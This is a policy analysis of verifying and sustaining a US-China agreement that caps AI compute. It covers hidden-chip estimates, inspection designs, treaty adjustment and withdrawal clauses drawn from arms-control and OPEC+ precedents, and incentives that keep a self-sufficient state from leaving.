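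The limit of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, which would make the search harder still. But the largest such run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Drafters can treat dispersed training as a reason to review the agreement regularly, but large sites still matter for now.

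### Could inspectors find 98.5 percent of the chips?

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario itself, each side is instead confident after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. About 1 percent of the chips cannot be traced through sales records. Satellite images later reveal half of those, and the two governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

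The records available today are much worse than that. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 amount to between 1.5 and 8 percent of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 5 percent, may remain unaccounted for even after a thorough ownership check. Beijing could find many of the chips inside China if it wanted to, so 98.5 percent might be realistic if both governments comply. The figure is much less convincing as a limit on what a cheating government could hide.

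The number of hidden chips also depends on what the percentage refers to. Alexander applies it first to all existing chips and then to China's alone. At the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s and the world had about 20 million, so 1.5 percent is either 30,000 or 300,000. If all 300,000 were in China, the country would be hiding 15 percent of its own compute.

In the smaller case, 30,000 of 2 million chips are hidden. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days.

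Yet Alexander reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures can be right, because one training run is a small part of the research needed to overtake everyone else. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them, 200 times the secret project's total, for AI research.

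Gan assumes that a project with four times the compute works twice as fast. At that rate, a secret project with 200 times less compute would work about 14 times more slowly, so it would need about 14 years to match one year of the open projects' progress at their earlier speed. This fits Alexander's figure, but it assumes that the secret project has to discover everything itself. Plan A would publish nearly all AI research, so the project could copy much of what it needed. If published methods halved the work, the project would need about seven years.

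How long a hidden project needs also depends on its target. By Gan's formula, a project with a fixed 1.5 percent of the leader's compute would need less than five years to close a six-month gap with a leader that had paused. A drafter should therefore not use the decade as the response window for a cap on training runs. The project could break such a cap within months, and how many hidden chips Washington or Beijing could safely ignore would depend on how much damage the resulting model could do.

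The estimate also covers only chips that exist when the search begins. Suppose 30,000 are hidden at the start and factory inspectors miss 2 percent of an annual output of 1.5 million. The hidden stock grows by 30,000 a year and reaches 120,000 after three years, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 24 days. Once China makes its own chips, missing a small share of factory output each year matters more than a small error in the original search.

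### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main difficulty in arms control. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it isn't cheating, but the same information may help its rival attack it or overtake it. If reassuring the rival takes more information than the state can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even if both would gain from having fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this tradeoff in disputes over Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

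Each country would be most reluctant to open the sites the other most wants to inspect, because inspections would also reveal information the other could use against it. A rival could use a list of data centers to choose targets. Factory inspectors would learn SMIC's yields and which imported parts it needs most, which would help Washington design its next export controls. American companies worry more about their models and training methods, because a Chinese inspector who learned those could help China catch up.

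Cankaya's design aims to protect models and customer data, which never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Each government relies only on its own computers. The parts that both must trust are simple optical ones, such as two glass fibers fused together to copy a signal, which either side can examine under a microscope. The owner receives a copy of everything the other side's devices send out.

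Small amounts of information could still leak. A device could deliberately produce a fault, and whether it did would convey one yes-or-no answer. Cankaya suggests limiting the number of faults and investigating any device that exceeds the limit. The inspecting state would also risk exposure each time it tried to steal something, so random checks protect the owner as well as the inspector.

Hashes can't hide a building's location, though, or hide factory yields from inspectors who have to count working chips. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centers away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least let inspectors visit one without seeing a missile base. For factories, the parties could choose inspectors from other countries and have them report only the total number of chips, but Washington would have to trust those inspectors.

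Military computing is the hardest case because exempting it from the agreement lets a government move forbidden work into a military data center, while including it means generals have to accept the other side's devices next to their own systems. Harack and colleagues think privacy-preserving checks could eventually cover secret work in data centers, but they doubt that states will accept detailed monitoring of AI in weapons.

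Friedman objects that no such arrangement works without trust, because the two governments would still have to rely on the initial declarations, the inspectors, the monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes. This is a fair criticism of the word "trustless", which Plan A's supporters use, but a weaker objection to the inspections themselves, because the parties can test many of these things and replace the ones that fail. A critic of the AI Futures Project also warns that governments could use access to AI traffic to spy on their own citizens. Keeping the data at the site protects it from the foreign government but does little to prevent this domestic spying.

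Ambiguous findings also need a procedure. If a system checks 10,000 pieces of work a day and one in a million produces an unexplained error, it will raise a false alarm about every 100 days. Cankaya wants engineers to learn what ordinary faults look like before the system goes into service, and both governments to agree in advance on how an investigation would move from one level of disclosure to the next. Without these steps, a cheating state could blame every failed check on a malfunction, or a real malfunction could end the agreement with an honest state.

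### Running both systems together

Washington should start data center inspections while foreign suppliers still provide some of China's chips, because those chips offer a way to test the inspections. Inspectors can compare two totals:

chips that should be in data centers = opening count + factory output + imports − scrapped chips

Suppose China starts with 2 million chips, makes 1.5 million, imports 400,000 and scraps 100,000. Inspectors should then find 3.8 million. If they find 3.74 million, the missing 60,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 48 days.

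Imported chips let inspectors measure how much their search misses. American exporters know the serial numbers of the 400,000 chips they sold. If inspectors can find only 392,000 of them, the search has missed 2 percent of these chips. The rate for Chinese-made chips could be higher, since a cheater would prefer to hide chips that no foreigner had recorded. But Washington would have a measured minimum error instead of a guess. Once imports stopped, it could no longer measure the error this way.

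If preparations began in 2027, the handover might look like this, with the same steps in both countries:

| Period | Counting through the supply chain | Checking data centers | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | preserve sales and production records; record serial numbers of exports | declare large sites and compare them with satellite images; try out the devices at one site in each country | engineers from both sides have tried to defeat the trial systems and fixed the faults |
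| 2028 | put inspectors in every AI chip factory | tap the outside connections of the largest sites; recompute samples, with no penalties yet | factory and site totals agree within a set margin for six months |
| 2029–2031 | keep the factory and export counts running | extend taps, recomputation and power sensors to every declared site; treat findings as evidence | a full year passes without an unexplained gap above the limit |
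| From 2032 | keep inspecting factories, even if exports have stopped | rely mainly on data center checks | review the limits as training needs less compute |

The trial sites should run ordinary commercial work or older models, so that a flaw in the devices doesn't expose anything vital. Harack and colleagues' five years of work would end around 2032 if it started in 2027, but China may be able to meet its ordinary demand for chips by about 2028. The agreement might therefore have to depend on factory inspectors, outer taps and intelligence for several years while engineers finish the rest.

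If the data center checks aren't ready when the supply records stop being useful, the parties can switch off any chips whose work they can't verify and have inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten take this cruder method from the MIRI draft. It would be expensive for both countries, so each would have a strong reason to get the verification devices working.

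## Writing clauses for a shift in bargaining power

Inspectors can tell each government how much compute the other has, but those figures will change over the life of an agreement. A ratio that Beijing accepts in 2027 may seem unfavorable by 2030, when Chinese factories could supply more chips than the ratio allows. Washington might also come to see the ratio as unfavorable if China caught up faster than expected. Drafters can decide beforehand which terms will change, by how much, and what happens if the two sides disagree.

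### Six clauses and what they are for

| Clause | What it does | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | ends the agreement, or one of its limits, on a set date | conditions nobody can forecast for long | both sides start preparing for the end before it comes |
| Scheduled review | brings the parties together at set intervals to reconsider the terms | new facts about technology or compliance | either side can block a change |
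| Automatic adjustment | changes a limit by timetable or formula, without a new decision | trends that both sides expect | the forecast may be wrong, or a party may manipulate the formula |
| Release, or "escalator" | lets a party exceed a limit once a rival has exceeded it | breaches, and build-ups by outsiders | a party may invent a breach as an excuse |
| Snapback | restores earlier penalties unless the parties agree to stop it | breaches that an ally of the accused would excuse | the penalties may have lost their force |
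| Withdrawal notice | makes a departing party wait before its obligations end | giving the others time to respond | a state in a hurry can ignore it |

If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, international law presumes that its members have no right to leave, as Koremenos notes in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), a study of how states design treaties.

### Why states limit how long they commit

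Governments often write treaties that end, even though a promise might seem more believable if it is harder to escape. In Koremenos's random sample of United Nations treaties, the typical treaty has a limited term and lets members withdraw, but has no escape clause to excuse them temporarily. More than 80 percent of the economic treaties have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

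Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains limits on an agreement's duration as a kind of insurance. Events may change what a deal is worth, and some states would not sign if they expected to be stuck with it. The paper predicts that these limits are more common when the future is uncertain and states dislike risk, and less common when the limits are costly. Its sample supports these predictions, although *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions and laws also strongly influence the choice.

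Changes in relative power are one source of this uncertainty. Koremenos (2002), in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, argues that well-chosen terms for duration and renegotiation can keep cooperation going through such changes, using the coffee trade as the main example. Exporting and importing countries set export quotas under agreements dating from 1962, 1968, 1976 and 1983 (Foli, *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*). Each new agreement let members redistribute the quotas. They suspended the quotas in 1989, when they could not agree on new ones.

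Frequent renegotiation can leave states too little time to learn how an agreement is working. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides its benefits. The more the results vary for unrelated reasons, the less the states learn and the less they gain from a chance to renegotiate. Suppose China's share of compute rises by two points in a year. The cap might be too loose, Huawei might have solved a memory problem, or a large American data center might have opened late. Reviewers could hardly tell after one year which of these was the cause.

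An expiry date creates a different problem for caps that depend on retaliation. In the last round before an agreement expires, there will be another round only if the parties renew. With the payoffs in Gan's example, a government that puts the chance of renewal below 37 percent would have reason to cheat in that last round, even if it cared about the future as much as the present.

The expiry date also affects which side will be stronger when the parties negotiate renewal. If an agreement signed in 2027 expired in 2030, China might already be able to meet its ordinary demand for chips. That would strengthen its bargaining position, so Beijing would like that date and Washington would not. They could compromise by letting the chip ratio expire in 2030 while inspections continue for several more years, so that each side knows what the other has when they negotiate the next ratio.

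### A cap that moves with the balance of power

Suppose an agreement limits American and Chinese chip stocks to a ratio of 4:1, which gives China 20 percent of their combined compute. Without an agreement, China's share would rise steadily to 33 percent in five years. Under a fixed cap, its reason to leave grows every year:

| Year | China's share without a deal | Gap under a fixed 4:1 cap | Ratio that would close the gap |
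|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0 | 4.0:1 |
| 1 | 22.7% | 2.7 points | 3.4:1 |
| 2 | 25.3% | 5.3 points | 2.9:1 |
| 3 | 28.0% | 8.0 points | 2.6:1 |
| 4 | 30.7% | 10.7 points | 2.3:1 |
| 5 | 33.3% | 13.3 points | 2.0:1 |

Five yearly reviews that each added about 2.7 points to China's share would close the gap. The US share would have fallen by the same amount without a deal, so Washington would give up less than it seems to.

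The reviews may not need to close the whole gap, because the agreement also lets China avoid a dangerous race. If Beijing thinks avoiding the race is worth 6 percentage points of share, it would leave in the third year if the cap were fixed, but it would stay if its share rose to 27.3 percent by the fifth year. Its share would have to grow by only about 1.5 points a year to reach that level, so the two governments could negotiate a yearly increase anywhere between 1.5 and 2.7 points.

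A larger Chinese share would also make a breakout faster. Moving the ratio from 4:1 to 2:1 would cut the catch-up time in Gan's example from 8 months to 6, so the same deterrence would require about a third more monitoring. Washington could reasonably insist that inspectors gain access to more sites before each increase in China's share.

Beijing also has reason for doubt, because Washington might refuse the third step after China has kept its side of the bargain for two years. If the step takes effect automatically, China can install the extra chips from its own factories without waiting for American approval. Because China can make these chips itself, the American concession is more believable than it would be if China still had to import them.

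### When the rule rewards building factories

The schedule in this example depends on what China's share would have been without a deal, which nobody can observe once a deal is in force. The drafters might instead tie each country's share to its audited chipmaking capacity, but that would give both countries a reason to build more factories.

Suppose American companies can make 4 million chips a year and Chinese companies 1 million, so China's share is 20 percent. If China adds capacity for another 500,000, its share rises to 27 percent. The United States can bring it back to 20 percent by adding capacity for 2 million more, but their combined capacity will then have grown by half, and each could break out much faster than before.

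OPEC+, an alliance of oil-exporting countries that limits its members' production, has adopted a rule of this kind. *New OPEC+ quotas ignite spending surge* (Bousso, 2025) describes a plan to set each member's 2027 quota at the same percentage of its capacity. Each year, auditors would estimate how much oil each country could bring into production within 90 days and sustain for a year. Bousso expects the rule to cause a surge in investment, especially in the Gulf states, where drilling is cheap. The Saudi energy minister presented this reward for investment as an advantage, and it may be one for an alliance worried about future oil shortages, but in a compute agreement it would undermine the limits. It is still uncertain how much extra capacity the oil rule will produce, because several members already had expansion plans.

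Some members also disputed the audits. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the auditors put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq and Kazakhstan complained that their figures were too low. On 29 November the alliance postponed the new system, and its next meeting is in June 2027. Delegates said the existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter.

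### Dates, audits and joint decisions as triggers

A date is the simplest trigger for changing a cap. Nobody can manipulate it, and the cap changes without further consent from either side. But a timetable written in 2027 may rest on a bad forecast. The schedule in the example gives China 33 percent, which is 8 points too many if China would have reached only 25 percent without a deal, and 12 points too few if it would have reached 45 percent.

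An audited indicator can correct some of this error. The parties could use it to adjust each yearly step by at most one point in either direction, which would put China's share in the fifth year between 28.3 and 38.3 percent. The two errors would shrink to about 3 and 7 points, and a country that built factories only to influence the audit would gain no more than one point a year. The number of chips in use would be a useless indicator, because the cap determines it.

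Joint decisions can take account of anything, including developments nobody foresaw when drafting the agreement, but a party that likes the current terms can refuse to change them. The terms that apply when the parties disagree therefore matter as much as the voting rule. An unchanged cap on training runs becomes looser in effect as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a looser cap only has to block every reduction. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP instead fell threefold each year unless both governments agreed to pause the decline, either government could insist on the reduction. After three years without a pause, the cap would be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

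### The naval treaties and Japan's exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan wanted a larger share but accepted the ratio together with a promise by all three not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then continue until a member gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. It also called for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, but had no timetable for changing the ratio.

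Japan gave notice in December 1934. It then demanded equal limits, which would have raised its share of the three navies' tonnage from 23 to 33 percent. When the others refused, it left the next naval conference in January 1936.

An adjustment clause based on shipbuilding capacity would probably not have helped, because it would have given Japan a smaller share than the treaty did. American industry was far larger than Japan's, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70 percent. Many Japanese naval officers also resented the ratio as a mark of inferior status, and only an equal ratio could have fixed that. This is another reason to give the United States and China the same limit on training runs, even if they accept different limits on total chips.

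Japan's two years' notice gave the other powers time to negotiate a replacement treaty before the old limits ended. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had already included a release clause. If a member felt threatened by an outsider's new ships, it could announce an increase in its own fleet, and the other members could then increase theirs in proportion. A compute agreement could treat a build-up in a third country the same way, so that the United States and China could respond without changing the ratio between them.

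The replacement treaty, signed by the United States, Britain and France in March 1936, limited battleship guns to 14 inches. According to Military Wiki, the members could raise the limit to 16 inches if Japan or Italy still refused to sign after 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the US Navy switched to the larger guns, having designed its new battleships to take either size. Britain needed its ships sooner and had already committed to 14-inch guns, so those ships did not benefit from the clause.

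Members could also exceed the treaty's limits on the size of ships if an outsider did. In early 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building battleships larger than the treaty allowed, and Japan would not say. They took the refusal as sufficient grounds and raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building the *Yamato*, at about 64,000 tons. A compute agreement could treat a refusal to answer as a trigger, so that a cheater could not delay the response by withholding evidence. But the other side would still have to guess how large its response should be.

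### The Iran deal's expiry dates and snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other governments set different expiry dates for different limits. The deal limited Iran's main centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. Limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep lasted 15 years, and inspectors could monitor its uranium ore for 25 years. It was sensible for inspections to outlast the limits, because the other governments would still have had some warning if Iran expanded its program once they expired.

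The expiry dates in the Iran nuclear deal also weakened support for it long before they arrived. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, when the main limits still had years to run, and gave their eventual expiry as one of the reasons. International inspectors had reported that Iran was complying with the main limits, and it began exceeding them only in 2019. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, and had no notice period to delay the American exit. Beijing could reasonably conclude that a future president might abandon a compute agreement even if China complied with it.

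Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran in the UN Security Council, so under the snapback clause the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. When the United States tried to use the clause in 2020, most Council members said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

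The snapback worked as a procedure, but it came six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Europeans' power to use it would have expired on 18 October 2025, so they had to act before then, whatever the state of negotiations. Russia and China called the move invalid, so it was doubtful that they would enforce the sanctions.

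Thirty days would also be too long for compute, since 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Restoring a ban on chip sales would do little to a country that makes its own. If both parties make their own chips, the injured side should instead regain, within days, the freedom to exceed its own cap, unless both agree to wait. That right should last as long as the cap, so that neither side faces a deadline for using it.

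### New START and the loss of inspections

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It had a ten-year term, which the parties could extend once by up to five years. They extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. The Trump administration had spent much of 2020 trying to bring China, whose arsenal was growing, into a new arrangement. Unlike the 1930 naval treaty, New START had no clause letting the two parties raise their limits in proportion in response to a third country.

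Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but it stopped providing data, and the United States then withheld much of its own. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but did not provide for suspension. General international law lets a state suspend a treaty after another party's serious violation, but *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) explains that many restrictions apply to prevent one breach from leading to another. The United States considered Russia's suspension legally invalid.

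In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments never formally agreed to this, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

Russia's suspension of New START left the treaty's limits in place without the inspections that checked them. The limits kept some value because each side could still watch the other's missile silos and submarine bases from space. A compute cap would lose much more of its value without inspections, because satellites can't show what the chips inside a building are doing. A draft should therefore treat a refusal of inspections as a breach and let the other side respond as it would to a data center over the limit. It should also allow more than one extension, since New START's drafters could not have known that the war in Ukraine would make a successor so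 hard to negotiate.

### Amendment and exit in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has no end date. A party may leave only if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", a common phrase in arms control treaties, but each party judges this for itself. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that has left could still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

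Review conferences would take place every three years, though the drafters say the interval may have to be shorter. They cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, so by the first conference a model trained at an unchanged cap would match one that took 27 times the compute three years earlier. The technical body can revise definitions and thresholds sooner, but either government can veto the changes. The drafters defend the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, though it can also block stricter ones.

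A party accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council then decides whether a violation took place. This decision also requires consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft's listed remedies include more monitoring, surrender of chips and sanctions, but not releasing the injured side from its own cap, because the drafters believe superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. Without that release, a party whose complaint is blocked has few options short of taking forceful measures on its own.

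Scher and colleagues are more careful in drafting the rules on chip production because they worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Their draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of the machines that make the chips. The council may also limit yearly production to the replacement of old chips plus modest growth, which would reduce the reward for building factories.

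A limit on output still leaves the factories in place. Suppose China has 2 million chips that last four years and may expand its stock by 10 percent a year. It would be allowed to make 700,000 chips a year. If its factories could make 1.5 million, it could make another 67,000 a month after leaving the agreement. The council would also need Chinese consent to impose the limit once the agreement had taken effect. The drafters of a real agreement should limit both output and factory capacity in the original text, while China still has reason to accept those limits.

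Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. Each government could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the parties could move important data centers to third countries. These measures would make it harder for a self-sufficient state to leave than a notice period would. They would also revive Beijing's original fear that a foreign government could shut off its computing power over an unrelated dispute, and American companies would face the same risk from Beijing.

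### Whether flexibility keeps states in

Flexible terms can make a stricter agreement possible at the start. Treaties tend to be only as strict as their most reluctant members will accept, according to *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of research on exit and escape clauses. A government may accept a tighter cap if it knows it can later revise the cap or leave. But easy exit also makes its promise less credible. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) argues that the strictness of exit clauses in investment treaties depends on domestic uncertainty and the severity of the commitment problem. For compute, uncertainty favors easy exit, because American and Chinese leaders don't know what they will want from AI in five years. The commitment problem favors strict exit terms, because each side needs assurance that the other won't leave as soon as it is ahead.

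Critics reply that adjustable terms invite endless demands. Iraq had repeatedly asked OPEC for a higher quota, and in June 2026 it threatened to leave unless it got one (Mahmoud 2026, *Iraq threatens to leave Opec if quota demands not met*). *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) argues that China would take part in an AI agreement only while it expected a comparative advantage from it. If so, Beijing would treat every review as a chance to get more, but a rigid cap would work no better, because Beijing would break it once it could.

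Drafters can limit the pressure by keeping some terms out of the reviews. The 1936 naval treaty, for instance, stated that building ships within its limits did not count as a change of circumstances, so a member could not use another's permitted ships as grounds for departing from its own declared building program. A compute agreement might divide its terms like this:

| Term | How it changes | If the parties disagree |
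|---|---|---|
| Ratio of total chips | yearly steps from 4:1 to 2:1, which an audit can move by one point of share | the scheduled step takes effect |
| Cap on training runs | falls each year at an agreed rate, equally for both | it keeps falling |
| Limits on chip factories | only by joint decision | they stay as they are |
| Inspections | continue for several years after the caps end | they continue |
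| Release after a breach or a refused inspection | the injured side may match the excess within days | the release stands until inspectors confirm that the breach has ended |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, with inspectors in place throughout | the other side may prepare to lift its own cap |

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 even though the alliance had repeatedly raised the baseline for its quota, which suggests that such terms can achieve only so much. It had grounds for wanting a larger quota, since its target for March was about 70 percent of the capacity it claimed, compared with about 84 percent for Saudi Arabia. But Halabi, Itayim and Calik, in *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path*, think it mainly wanted freedom to respond to the market without negotiating. By September it was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota would have allowed,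 according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), though its national oil company disputes the data. The war with Iran and a growing rift with Saudi Arabia make the case hard to interpret. Still, if the UAE did value its freedom more than a larger quota, raising its baseline again would not have kept it in. A Chinese government that felt the same way about compute would need some benefit from staying other than a larger share of chips.

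## Giving a self-sufficient state reasons to stay

A government that can make its own AI chips will stay under a compute cap only if staying gives it something it values. Nuclear diplomacy gives some reason to think such incentives can work. The political scientist William Spaniel writes in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019) that more than five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have done so. He attributes the difference to agreements in which other states made it worthwhile not to build them.

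### Why a state might keep taking the payment

Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* models two states that divide disputed benefits in every period. One of them could build nuclear weapons, at a cost, and then demand a larger share. The other can offer concessions to dissuade it, but no outside party enforces the deal.

Suppose two states divide 100 units in each period. The first state gets 40 without weapons and would get 60 with them, but the weapons would cost it 5 per period. It would do just as well with 55 and no weapons, and its rival would keep 45 instead of 40. If the rival stops paying, the first state builds the weapons and the rival is back to 40. If the first state takes the 55 and builds anyway, it spends 5 to gain 5. Neither state has a reason to break the deal, even though they don't trust each other.

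Concessions are not always necessary. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) finds that a state will not build weapons if its rival would go to war to stop it, or if the weapons cost more than the better terms they would win are worth. If weapons are very cheap, however, the state could demand so much that its rival would lose interest in a deal and might attack instead, according to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012). A state can therefore gain by making weapons more expensive for itself to build. China might likewise benefit from keeping its chips at monitored sites, where a forbidden training run would be harder to start, because Washington would then have more reason to keep making concessions.

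The deal also depends on the state remaining able to build. If it expects to lose that ability, it knows that its rival will stop providing benefits afterwards, so it builds while it can. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2016) treats this as one of two main reasons why such deals fail. Although Chinese self-sufficiency weakens Washington's threats, it therefore makes Washington's promises more believable, because China could leave if the benefits stopped.

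The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. The book's cases include South Korea, Japan, Australia, Egypt and the Soviet successor states. Some relied on American protection, and others lacked money or had leaders who doubted they needed the bomb. South Korea in the 1970s could not easily defy the country whose troops defended it, so its restraint is poor evidence that payment works on a state that doesn't depend on the payer.

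### Comparing staying with leaving

A nuclear program costs money for years before it produces a weapon. But a state leaving a compute agreement already has the chips, so it might gain a lot immediately, for example from a model that nobody else has.

Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 6 a year to China. Leaving would bring 15 in the first year and 4 in every later year, after the United States had responded. Each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before:

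staying = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60

leaving = 15 + 0.9 × 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 51

China stays. If self-sufficiency raises the later value of leaving from 4 to 5.5 a year, leaving is worth 64.5, and China leaves unless staying pays at least 6.45 a year. In general:

lowest yearly value that keeps a state in = 0.1 × first-year gain + 0.9 × later yearly value

| Situation | Value of leaving | Staying must pay each year |
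|---|---|---|
| Before self-sufficiency | 51 | 5.10 |
| After self-sufficiency | 64.5 | 6.45 |
| After, with a faster response that cuts the first-year gain to 10 | 59.5 | 5.95 |
| After, with a first-year gain of 30 | 79.5 | 7.95 |
| After, if each year counts only 0.8 times the one before | 37 | 7.40 |

With the faster response, the original payment of 6 a year is enough again, so better inspections can replace some of the payment. An impatient government needs a larger payment to stay because it cares more about the first-year gain.

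Most of the 6 a year might come from the value of American restraint rather than from Washington's budget, and extra benefits would only have to supply the missing 0.45. But self-sufficiency may also make staying less valuable. If access to foreign chips accounted for 1 of the 6, and China now values that access at 0.2, staying is worth 5.2 and the shortfall is 1.25.

The benefits also have to keep arriving. Suppose China receives 20 in the first year and 5 a year after that. On the day it signs, staying is worth 65 and leaving is worth 64.5. A year later, leaving is still worth 64.5 but staying is worth only 50, so the large initial benefit would secure just one year of compliance.

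Uncertainty is the other main reason Spaniel gives for failure. Washington may not know whether China's later value of leaving is 4 or 5.5, and China has a strong incentive to say 5.5. If the two are equally likely, raising the value of staying to 5.10 has an even chance of failing. Raising it to 6.45 takes another 1.35 a year but keeps China in whichever value is correct. The larger offer is better if keeping China in the agreement is worth more than 2.7 a year to Washington. If it is worth less than that, Washington would rationally offer less and accept some risk that China leaves.

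The same calculation applies to the United States, which may be more tempted to leave if its companies are close to a breakthrough. Beijing could offer stricter inspections, a secure supply of rare earths, or access to the Chinese market for American AI companies.

### What the parties could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Much of the literature on benefit sharing is about poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), for instance, is concerned with billions of people whom AI development might otherwise leave out. China can already build advanced AI, so it might have little interest in benefits that would greatly help a country like Kenya.

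| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Could China supply it itself? | Would it strengthen a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | online access at once; downloaded models never | partly, with somewhat older models | yes, if developers can learn from the answers |
| Shared computing capacity | easily if it is abroad, hardly if it is in China | increasingly | yes, directly |
| Joint safety research | only future results | partly | somewhat, since reliable models are also more useful |
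| Market access | yes, if enough governments act together | no | yes, through sales |
| A share of AI revenue | future payments, yes | only from its own companies | yes, since money can buy chips |
| An equal vote | only by changing or breaking the agreement | no | it gives the rival power to block decisions |

Model access is easy to control. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests offering models that are one to three generations old, slowed down or limited to particular uses. But if Chinese companies are six months behind, a model that reaches them a year late is worse than their own. A current model would be a better inducement, though Chinese developers might imitate it. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that helping a lagging state catch up can intensify a race, because that state then has a better chance of winning.

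Shared computing has a similar problem. Several governments could pool chips, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, and a cloud provider could adjust or end each member's access. But once China can meet its own demand, it will have little need for the pool. The agreement is also meant to limit computing power, so the pool would have to count toward China's cap.

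Joint safety research helps both governments even if they remain rivals, and it could lower the risk of catastrophe for both if each matches the other's work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for an international laboratory. A state that left would keep the findings it already had, so the laboratory would retain members only while it continued to produce useful findings.

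Access to foreign customers is one benefit that may become more valuable as a state becomes self-sufficient. Once Huawei can make more chips than China needs, it will want to sell them abroad. An agreement could guarantee members access to each other's markets for chips and AI services, and protect the supply of foreign equipment that Chinese factories still need. The US government would dislike helping Huawei grow, and would probably insist that every exported chip go to a monitored site.

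Sharing revenue works as insurance. Suppose each country receives 5 percent of the other's AI revenue. If American companies pull far ahead, China's income from them rises just as it has more reason to fear being left behind, and the reverse holds if China takes the lead. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, which would have a similar effect without a new vote each year. It would be hard to persuade voters to accept such payments. Only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023, and that aid did not go to their main military rival.

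An equal vote takes almost no resources to provide, and China cannot get one outside the agreement. It would let Beijing block changes to the cap that favor Washington. It would also treat the two countries as equals, and Japan's experience under the naval treaties suggests that equal status can matter a great deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that joint decision-making could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, even in a project limited to American allies. With two equal votes, neither country could be outvoted but they could deadlock, so the agreement would still need default terms for disputes.

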